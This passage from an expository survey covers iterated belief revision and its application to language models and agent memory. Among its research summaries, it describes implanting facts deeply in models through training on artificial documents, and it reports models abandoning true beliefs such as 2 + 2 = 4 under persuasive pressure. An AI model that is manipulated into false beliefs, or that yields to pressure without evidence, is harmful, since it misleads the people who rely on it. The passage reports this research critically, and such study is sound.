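| Policy | Ranking after learning ¬p | Beliefs after then learning p↔q |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | ¬pq, pq, ¬p¬q, p¬q | Pump on, water flowing |
| Restrained | ¬pq, pq, ¬p¬q, p¬q | Pump on, water flowing |
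| Darwiche and Pearl's operator | ¬pq, then pq and ¬p¬q tied, then p¬q | Pump and water agree, no view on either |
| Lexicographic | ¬pq, ¬p¬q, pq, p¬q | Pump off, no water |

Under natural revision, the controller oddly goes back to believing that the pump is on, even though the two messages are compatible and together imply that the pump is off and no water is flowing. This happens because its original beliefs already agreed with the second message, and natural revision gave the first message no lasting weight. In general, if a new message contradicts the reasoner's current beliefs, natural revision leaves the reasoner with exactly the beliefs it would have had without the previous message.

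Darwiche and Pearl objected to natural revision with an example. We see an animal that looks like a bird, and then notice that it is red. An expert tells us that it is not a bird. Under natural revision we lose the belief that it is red, though being red has nothing to do with being a bird. This happens because the worlds in which it is not a bird were equally plausible at the start, whether it was red or not, and natural revision did not change their ranking when we saw the colour.

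Booth and Meyer, and independently Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher, proposed a postulate that rules this out:

- Independence: if ¬x ∉ Bel(E\*y), then x ∈ Bel(E\*x\*y). If y alone would not have led the reasoner to reject x, then a reasoner that learns x and then y keeps x.

Independence requires that if a world where x is true ranked at least level with a world where x is false, it must rank strictly ahead after revision by x. This implies both C3 and C4. Of the policies in the table, only natural revision violates Independence. Restrained revision is the most conservative policy that satisfies it along with C1, C2 and the corrected AGM postulates.

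The pump ranking has no ties, so restrained revision gives the same answer there as natural revision. Booth and Meyer describe restrained revision with a rule about messages that counteract, meaning that learning either one alone would lead the reasoner to disbelieve the other. If x and y counteract, a reasoner that learns x and then y ends with the beliefs it would have from y alone. Otherwise it ends with those it would have from x and y together. The controller's messages counteract, because from ¬p alone it concludes that water is flowing with the pump off, and from p↔q alone it concludes that the pump is on. Lexicographic revision follows the same rule, except that it drops the earlier message only when the two are logically inconsistent.

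### Spohn's ranking functions

Under all these policies, a rumour and a laboratory test change the ranking equally. Spohn's theory instead attaches a strength to each piece of news. *Parallel Belief Revision* describes his ranking function, κ (kappa), as a grading of worlds by how implausible they are. In the simple version, the grades are whole numbers from 0 upwards, with at least one world at 0. A sentence has the rank of the most plausible world where it is true. The strength of a belief is the rank of its negation. In the controller's original ranking, this equals the belief's entrenchment, which is 1 for p and 2 for q.

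To learn x with strength n, the reasoner does two things:

1. It subtracts κ(x) from the rank of every world in which x is true, so that the best of them reaches 0.
2. It subtracts κ(¬x) from the rank of every world in which x is false, and then adds n.

Before the controller learns ¬p with strength 2, κ(¬p) is 1 and κ(p) is 0. The update lowers the ranks of the worlds where the pump is not running by one and raises the ranks of the others by two.

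| World | Original rank | After learning ¬p with strength 2 | After then learning p with strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pq | 0 | 0 − 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| ¬pq | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |
| ¬p¬q | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 |
| p¬q | 3 | 3 − 0 + 2 = 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

The last column is the original ranking. A reasoner can undo any such change by learning the opposite proposition with the strength at which it previously believed that proposition, here 1. Lexicographic revision cannot be undone this way. If the controller learns ¬p and then p by lexicographic revision, it ranks the worlds pq, p¬q, ¬pq, ¬p¬q. If it then learns that no water is flowing, it concludes that the pump is running dry, which it originally considered the least plausible combination.

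The strength given to the first message also affects what the controller concludes from the second. After ¬p with strength 2, the world ¬p¬q has rank 1 and pq has rank 2, so on learning p↔q the controller concludes that the pump is off and no water is flowing. With strength 1 the two worlds tie. If ¬p¬q had started at rank 4 instead of 2, then with strength 1 the controller would conclude that the pump is on. A single revision depends only on the order of the ranks, but a series also depends on the distances between them.

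Learning ¬p with strength 0 puts both pq and ¬pq at 0. The controller then holds no belief about the pump but still believes that water is flowing, so the same rule also covers contraction.

Spohn's rule closely resembles Jeffrey conditionalisation, a method for changing probabilities when evidence is uncertain. In Jeffrey conditionalisation, the reasoner sets a new probability for x and rescales the probabilities of the worlds within x and within ¬x. Delgrande et al. (2025) use this method to specify how a probability-based epistemic state should change, and relate the result to iterated revision.

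### Which rankings a policy can reach

Postulates limit what each revision step may do. In 2025, Liberatore compared what ten revision policies can achieve over a series of steps.

Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision can all produce any ranking from complete ignorance, the state in which all worlds are equally plausible. This is done by describing the worlds one at a time, beginning with the least plausible. To give a blank controller the original pump ranking, an engineer would send it the messages p¬q, ¬p¬q, ¬pq and pq. Each message describes a complete situation and makes that world the most plausible. Sending the same four messages in the opposite order reverses the ranking. At least three of the four messages are false, so although the ranking can be reached, this method gives no reason to expect that honest reports would lead to it.

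None of the three can make two unequally ranked worlds equal, because their steps split groups of tied worlds but never merge different groups. Suppose an inspection shows that the light and the meter are equally unreliable, so that ¬pq and p¬q should be tied. No series of messages will tie them under any of the three. Spohn's rule can, as in the earlier tie at strength 1.

Severe revision and several related policies do merge ranks, and they can turn any ranking into any other except complete ignorance. Full meet revision, by contrast, cannot even build every ranking from ignorance, because it leaves at most two levels. Liberatore proved that no policy can return to ignorance if it makes the reasoner believe the news and changes nothing when the news is a tautology:

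1. Suppose learning x leaves all worlds level.
2. The reasoner believes x, so x is true in every world in first place, which is now every world.
3. So x is a tautology, and learning it changed nothing. The reasoner was already ignorant.

Radical revision is an exception to the theorem because it treats the least plausible worlds as impossible. If new information is true only in those worlds, revising by it erases the whole ranking. None of the ten policies can turn every ranking into every other, and Liberatore writes that none has "emerged as the sole winner" in more than thirty years. He does not count every missing ability as a defect, since an application may not need it and a designer can combine policies. Lexicographic and full meet revision, used together, can reach every ranking except the one that represents ignorance.

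### Training a neural network as repeated revision

Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, describes the training of a neural network as a series of belief changes. He considers networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose single output is rounded to yes or no. Each input represents an atom, so each combination of input values is a world. The combinations that produce a yes define a belief set, which can change whenever training adjusts the network's weights.

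In his first example, a network with three inputs learns to answer yes when at least two of them are 1. It starts by answering yes to all eight input combinations, which corresponds to believing only tautologies. It then answers yes to seven of them (a∨b∨c), to six (a∨b), and finally to the correct four. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 62.5%, 75% and 100%.

Aravanis had earlier shown that each step of such a series amounts to a full meet revision followed by a full meet contraction. But full meet revision violates C2, because it erases the order of the worlds outside the new belief set. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) extends the Darwiche–Pearl and independence postulates to agents with beliefs about one another, and finds that full meet revision violates C2 in that setting too.

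The new theorem replaces full meet change with lexicographic revision and its contraction counterpart, moderate contraction. The same two operations account for every step of training. Where successive belief sets overlap, the revision removes the inputs whose answer changes to no, and the contraction adds those whose answer changes to yes.

The theorem assumes that, as training moves from any stage to a later one, the set of inputs on which the network disagrees with the later stage only shrinks. For yes-or-no answers, this means that the network changes its answer to each input at most once. Aravanis says that training often meets this condition but is not guaranteed to. His evidence is the three-input network and one that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 30 images of 100 black or white pixels, and ended with 29 of the 30 right. But 100 pixels allow about 10³⁰ different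 images, so 30 of them are very little evidence about whether the condition holds for the network as a whole. Networks trained for longer on noisy data often lose answers they had already got right.

The theorem is also weaker than it may sound, because Aravanis constructs the new information at each step from the belief sets before and after it. The theorem therefore gives a consistent description of each training step, but it doesn't explain why the network took that step or predict the next one. Nicolas Schwind and colleagues, whose work Aravanis discusses, built a learning system out of belief change. They use improvement operators, which make new information more plausible each time it arrives without requiring the reasoner to believe it at once. Their system performed competitively with standard methods at sorting examples into two classes, which seems the more useful result so far.

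### Whether one policy could suit every case

There is a strong argument for lexicographic revision when every message is true. Suppose that the pump is off and no water is flowing, and that the controller keeps receiving two true messages in turn, ¬p and p↔q. Under lexicographic revision, the controller reaches the truth after two messages and stays there. Under natural revision, ¬p leads it to believe that the pump is off and water is flowing, and p↔q then returns it to its original ranking. It repeats this cycle for ever and never combines the two messages. Restrained revision does the same, because the ranking has no ties to break.

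Aravanis reports that Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets proved in 2011 that, if the number of worlds is finite, repeated true messages eventually settle a reasoner's beliefs under lexicographic revision but may not under natural revision. With Nina Gierasimczuk, they later showed that lexicographic revision is, under suitable assumptions, a universal learning method, meaning it can find the truth whenever any method could. Natural revision is not universal in general, though a 2025 paper by Edoardo Baccini and colleagues identifies finite settings in which it is.

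When messages can be false, recency is a poor guide to which ones to keep. Booth and Meyer describe a visitor to a wildlife park who sees a red creature in the distance. A local says that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature comes closer and is plainly not a bird. Under lexicographic revision, the visitor concludes that the creature is not red, because the local's remark is more recent than the first sighting. Under restrained revision, the visitor sensibly rejects the remark and still believes that the creature is red.

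Darwiche and Pearl give an example that favours the opposite policy. We believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then receive persuasive evidence that John did it, followed by persuasive evidence that Mary did. With restrained revision, we conclude that John is innocent. Darwiche and Pearl argue that we should instead conclude that both were involved, as we do with lexicographic revision.

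In both cases, the last message leaves two main candidates, one that fits the original belief and one that fits the message in between. A policy based only on the order of the worlds gives no good reason to treat the cases differently. But their sources differ. The visitor saw the colour but had only a stranger's word for the rule, whereas the belief in a single murderer was an assumption and the evidence against John was strong.

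Spohn's numbers can express this. Suppose the visitor ranks the worlds in which the creature is not red at 3 and accepts the local's rule with strength 1. When the creature proves not to be a bird, "red" has rank 1 and "not red" rank 3, so the visitor still believes it is red. In the murder case, suppose "both" starts at rank 1 and the evidence against John has strength 3. When the evidence against Mary arrives, "both" has rank 1 and "Mary alone" rank 3, so we conclude that both did it.

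This is the best answer available, but somebody has to supply a strength for every message as well as ranks for the worlds, and no postulate determines either. Booth and Meyer suggest enriching the epistemic state until it can indicate which policy suits the context. In *Simplicial Semantics for Belief Revision*, Sink (2026) ranks worlds by how many agents' points of view they share. This approach also runs into trouble with repeated revision, and Sink considers giving agents a memory of earlier announcements. *Belief Revision with General Epistemic States* argues instead that even a complete ranking of worlds demands too much of a reasoner.

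## Belief revision in language models and agent memory

The methods so far need a store whose contents can be listed as sentences, worlds or ranks. Suppose instead that the pump controller is a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Its information about pumps is stored in billions of numerical parameters, where no engineer can find the sentence "the pump is on" and delete it. The model may accept two statements and reject what follows from them, so its beliefs are not closed under logical consequence. It also has no explicit ordering of which beliefs to give up first.

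An engineer can still change a model's answers by altering its parameters or by giving it new information as text. The text can come from the current conversation or from a memory, a record outside the network from which a program fetches passages for the model to read. AI agents, programs in which a model pursues goals over time, often draw on all of these. An agent's beliefs can therefore be spread across its parameters, memory, fetched passages and summaries, which can contradict one another.

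### Editing a fact inside a network

Model editing means altering a language model's parameters to install a fact. A request usually pairs a prompt, such as "Beyoncé's latest album is", with the desired completion, "Cowboy Carter". A program adjusts the parameters until the model produces that completion. The edit should also change the model's answers to related questions without affecting its answers to unrelated ones.

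Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, object that nobody has settled which related answers should change after an edit. Several of their twelve problems are old ones from belief revision. If an engineer edits a model to believe that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, the model could conclude that both are American or that both are Canadian. If the edit says that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear what the model should believe about the rocks the Apollo missions brought back. Even from an ordinary observation, two reasoners with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions, so a tester who does not know a model's other beliefs cannot tell whether its conclusion is a mistake.

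Another problem is that edit requests such as "The Space Needle is in London" come with no source or evidence. A designer may want the model to accept any edit from its engineers but resist the same sentence from a stranger, and the usual tests don't distinguish these cases. Test data is also hard to produce because experts may reasonably disagree about what the model should believe, such as how likely a newly discovered vertebrate is to be venomous. Most tests replace a true answer with a false one, although a user would normally want the reverse, and earlier work found falsehoods easier to install than corrections.

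The remaining problems concern whether the model has beliefs to edit. It learned from many authors and may imitate whichever one the context suggests, so an edit might affect only some of these imitations. Its training text never changed, so it had no practice in revising. It can also express confidence either by giving the answer "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80% or by writing that it is 80% sure, and an edit to one may not affect the other.

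Hase and colleagues invented a small world so that they would know the right answers. They took people and facts from the database Wikidata and added dependencies. For example, where a person studied makes some occupations more likely. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world and trained a small language model on them from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, which gave the correct probabilities after each of 5,000 edits.

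After the edits, the language model gave the requested answer every time. According to the Bayesian model, some edits should also have changed a dependent answer, such as a person's most likely occupation after a change of university. The language model had answered 97% of those dependent questions correctly before the edit, but only 1% afterwards. Its answers about other people barely changed. In AGM's terms, the edits satisfied success and left unrelated beliefs alone, but the model did not revise the beliefs that depended on the edited ones. Hase and colleagues used one editing method and a model of 83 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and they acknowledge that a larger one might do better.

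Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply other methods implant a fact in a model. They checked whether the fact affected estimates several steps removed from it, whether it survived direct challenge, and whether the network represented it the way it represents genuine knowledge. Prompting and direct edits to the network's internals failed to implant facts deeply. Training on many artificial documents written as if the fact were true often succeeded. This partly answers the worry that a few adjustments to one sentence cannot amount to revision, though the documents may have stated some of the consequences that the model would otherwise have had to infer. Even after this training, facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle, much as weakly entrenched beliefs would.

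### Whether a model ought to be coherent

The 1% result is a failure of rationality only if the model was under some obligation to be rational. A toaster has no such obligation. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that the answer depends on how the model was trained:

1. A belief is defective if it is false. States without this standard, such as imaginings, are not beliefs.
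2. A model trained only to predict text has internal states that do their job when they predict the text well. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so a good predictor has no reason to be consistent.
3. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of what those states are for. The world contains no contradictions, so states that aim to describe it should contain none either.

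To measure a model's degree of belief in p, they propose asking it whether p is true, then dividing the probability of an answer that means yes by the total probability of answers that mean yes or no. If "yes" gets 0.6, "no" gets 0.2 and evasive replies get the rest, the model's credence in p is 0.75.

These credences should satisfy the laws of probability, for a reason James Joyce gave in 1998. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to both "the pump is on" and "the pump is off". Whichever is true, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Giving 0.5 to each lowers the sum to 0.5, so the incoherent credences are less accurate whether the pump is on or off.

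Hofweber and colleagues don't extend this to changes of belief over time. A norm for revision governs how to respond to evidence, and they doubt that present models have evidence. Engineers edit a model from outside, but coherence norms still apply to the edited model. On their view, then, the model that kept the wrong occupations is at fault for what it now believes, but not for how it came to believe it.

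That seems too strict for a model that reads a flow meter through a software tool. The reading depends on the water just as it does for a human controller, so it is hard to see why only the human would have evidence. Hofweber and colleagues do allow that future models could come under such norms. Their definition of credence is also narrow, since it takes answers at face value and cannot cover a model that lies.

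Later measurements suggest that coherence is at least useful. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability. Under this law, for example, the probability that water is flowing must equal the average of its probabilities with the pump on and with the pump off, weighted by how likely each pump state is. The models differed about 4.5-fold in how closely they followed the law. Persistent incoherence on a question was a sign that the model's answer was wrong, and was unrelated to how long the model had reasoned.

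### Withdrawing one reason out of two

When a language model receives new information as text, its parameters stay fixed and it has to work out the change as it reads. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models recognize that a conclusion can still hold after one of the reasons for it is lost. An example is the controller whose light proves faulty while its meter still shows a flow.

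In their simplest task, a model chooses among three candidates. Anyone with priority wins, and otherwise the highest score wins. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model picks B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still right, because B has the highest score. In a matching set of cases another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change. Park and colleagues ran this on ten models with openly available parameters, and adapted three existing sets of reasoning problems in the same way. One of them, bAbI, involves tracking a changing situation, and the other two involve logical inference. The figures are average percentages of correct answers:

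| Task | Before the withdrawal | Should stay, immediate answer | Should stay, brief reasoning first | Should change, immediate answer | Should change, brief reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

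The 93.1% is less impressive than it looks. In some of the written reasoning, a model treats the withdrawal of a candidate's priority as if it disqualified the candidate, and compares only the other two. A model that always did this would be right whenever the answer should change, because the best of the other two is then the best overall, but wrong whenever the answer should stay the same. In terms of contraction, it gives up the conclusion when told to give up only one premise.

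The models also differed widely. When the candidate should have stayed the same, Qwen3-14B was right 17.1% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 91.1%. Instructing models to consider the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 points on average across the four tasks in cases where the answer should stay. Fine-tuning on examples of the candidate task brought all five fine-tuned models to at least 98.8% on such cases, but improved the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points. Park and colleagues leave open whether the models learned to reassess evidence or learned the pattern of the task.

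Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, found the opposite failure. He tested four small models, Phi-4-mini and three versions of Qwen3, by giving them premises and a question, then adding or removing one premise and asking again. When a model's first answer was right but the edit should have changed it, the two larger Qwen3 models kept the old answer 60% of the time. The smallest answered "uncertain" to everything after the edit. Phi-4-mini did best, with 95% right before the edit and 85% after.

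Dhanda tested two of the models on 30 cases each and the other two on 20, so Qwen3-4B's fall from 65% to 45% is a drop from 13 right answers to 9. These samples are large enough to show that the failure occurs but too small to compare the models.

Both studies tested Qwen3-4B, and its results help to explain the conflict between them. In the candidate task of Park and colleagues, it changed its answer readily. It was right in every case that called for a change but in only 29.2% of those that did not. On ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles that both studies used, it was right in only 15.4% of the cases that called for a change. Dhanda found it wrong on every ProofWriter puzzle from which he had removed a supporting premise. Whether this model revises too much or too little therefore depends on the task, and a single score for "belief revision" would describe it badly.

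*DERELAB* (2026) tests how relevant and irrelevant updates affect a model's answers. It uses chains of categories like those in the Tweety example, and each update either lies on the path to the question or concerns a separate branch. Five of nine models lost confidence in the correct answer as the chain grew longer. In some others, updates about the separate branch disturbed the answers as much as relevant updates did, which Parikh's relevance axiom forbids. GPT-5.1 showed neither fault.

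### Pressure without evidence

AGM allows a reasoner to defend a firmly held belief by giving up a weaker one. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models do this for five statements, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They appealed to friendship, or argued that a model which has only learned from data cannot check its own reasoning and so has no right to reject any claim. They gave no evidence against the statements themselves. A reasoner with a sensible ranking of its beliefs could admit that it had no answer to the argument and still believe that 2 + 2 = 4.

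Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Every model gave way to at least one line of persuasion. Several of the newer models resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked on older ones and yielded only to the philosophical arguments. Sokol and colleagues report that the models kept their positions when they had a rebuttal and withdrew them when they did not.

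Under this strict criterion, a model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood, or merely suspended judgement, in any one of five conversations of up to 20 turns. It therefore had up to 100 chances to fail on each statement. A model with an independent 1% chance of slipping at each turn would fail 63% of the time over 100 turns. Sokol and colleagues report no rates and tested no people, so their result shows that these models can lose such a belief under pressure, but not how easily, or whether they lose it more easily than people do.

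### Records that pile up

An agent's memory lasts beyond a single conversation. The simplest design appends every new statement to a store and retrieves those most similar to the current question. Orogat (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, describes a problem with this design. If a user says that a project is due on March 15 and later that the deadline has moved to April 20, both records stay in the store with equal standing, and a question about the deadline may retrieve the older one.

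The six conditions Orogat proposes for a correct memory do not come from AGM. Some loosely resemble it: a query must return the latest value as current, and a change to one item must trigger a check of the items that depend on it. Others have no counterpart in AGM. The memory must stay within a size limit, and each reading of an item must make the system less likely to let it fade, whereas in AGM a question never changes the reasoner's state.

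Many changes are harder to spot than a new deadline. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says that they cycle to work, and months later mentions that they have broken a leg. The user doesn't mention cycling in the second message, but an assistant that then plans a bicycle commute has failed to infer that they can't currently cycle. This is update rather than revision, since the first statement was true when the user made it. *STALE* contains 400 such scenarios, with the two messages placed within up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. It tests each scenario with a direct question about the old fact, a question that wrongly assumes it is still true, and an ordinary request that depends on the new fact.

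The best model tested got 55.2% right overall. Systems often found the new message but failed to act on it. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest named in any of these tests of revision, but stronger ones have come out since, so the figure is weak evidence of what the best models could do by the end of 2026. Some of the scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the answer marked correct is that the user no longer lives in Portland, though the user could be on holiday.

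Some memory systems use a language model to decide what each new message replaces. *StaleBench* (2026) compares four of them and finds a different failure in each. Graphiti marks outdated facts but does not use those marks when it retrieves facts. Mem0 removed the step that chooses between old and new facts from one release to the next. LangMem either keeps everything or rewrites it as a chronology, depending on which model it uses. ERASE, when run with a small model, changed facts that the new message had not mentioned. A system that can delete stale facts will also delete good ones unless a strong model makes these decisions.

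*PACMI* (2026) returns to truth maintenance and links each remembered statement to the statements it depends on, so that a program can find everything that new information undermines. Human annotators supplied the links in its tests. In Doyle's system a problem-solving program reported each inference, but nothing does this for chat messages, so a way to extract the links from text is still needed.

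### The postulates as a specification

Young Bin Park's *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (2026) uses AGM as the specification for Kumiho, a memory system sold by the company he writes for. Kumiho stores beliefs as items in a graph and never alters a stored version. If a client who preferred warm colours now prefers cool ones, the system adds a new version, links it to the old one as its replacement, and moves a pointer that marks the current version. The old version remains available on explicit request. Other links record which conclusions depend on which beliefs, so the system can list the conclusions that may need review.

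Park treats the store as a belief base and argues that this operation satisfies five of the basic postulates for revision: success, inclusion, vacuity, consistency and extensionality. Closure does not apply because a base need not be closed under logical consequence. He adds two of Hansson's conditions for bases, relevance and core-retainment, though relevance implies core-retainment. He rejects recovery because stored versions never change. This matters little, since contraction on bases often violates recovery anyway. He leaves open whether superexpansion and subexpansion hold, and a pointer to the latest version contains no ranking that would ensure them.

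The proofs hold for a very simple logic whose basic sentences each link two things by a relation, such as "client prefers warm colours". Park chose this logic partly to avoid the impossibility results for ontologies. The program itself passed all 49 of his automated test scenarios, which covered the seven postulates and included rapid series of revisions and long chains of dependent beliefs.

These tests can catch a programming error, such as a pointer that fails to move, but the proofs are needed to show that the postulates hold for every input. Neither the tests nor the proofs cover the step from conversation to stored sentence, where much of the difficulty lies. In such a logic, "the user cycles to work" and "the user has a broken leg" do not contradict each other. The vacuity postulate therefore requires the system to add the second and remove nothing, so a memory could satisfy all seven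 postulates and still list cycling as the user's current way of getting to work.

The tests also do not show that the model acts on what the memory contains. *Operative Contexts*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, distinguishes stored memory from the information that guides an agent's behaviour, and warns that outdated information can guide an action without the user seeing it.

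Park's own results illustrate the gap. He used a benchmark of 401 questions that test whether a system remembers a relevant constraint when the request doesn't resemble the original remark. Kumiho found the right memory for 395 of them (98.5%), but only 93.3% of its answers were right. The benchmark's developers got results in the mid-80s when they repeated the test, still far above the 45.7% of the best published alternative. Park's abstract attributes the whole shortfall to the answering model making things up even with the right memory in front of it. His figures imply that this explains about 21 of the 27 wrong answers, and that the memory search missed the other six. Those 21 answers count against his argument elsewhere that the model has nothing to hallucinate from because Kumiho's graph contains no invented information.
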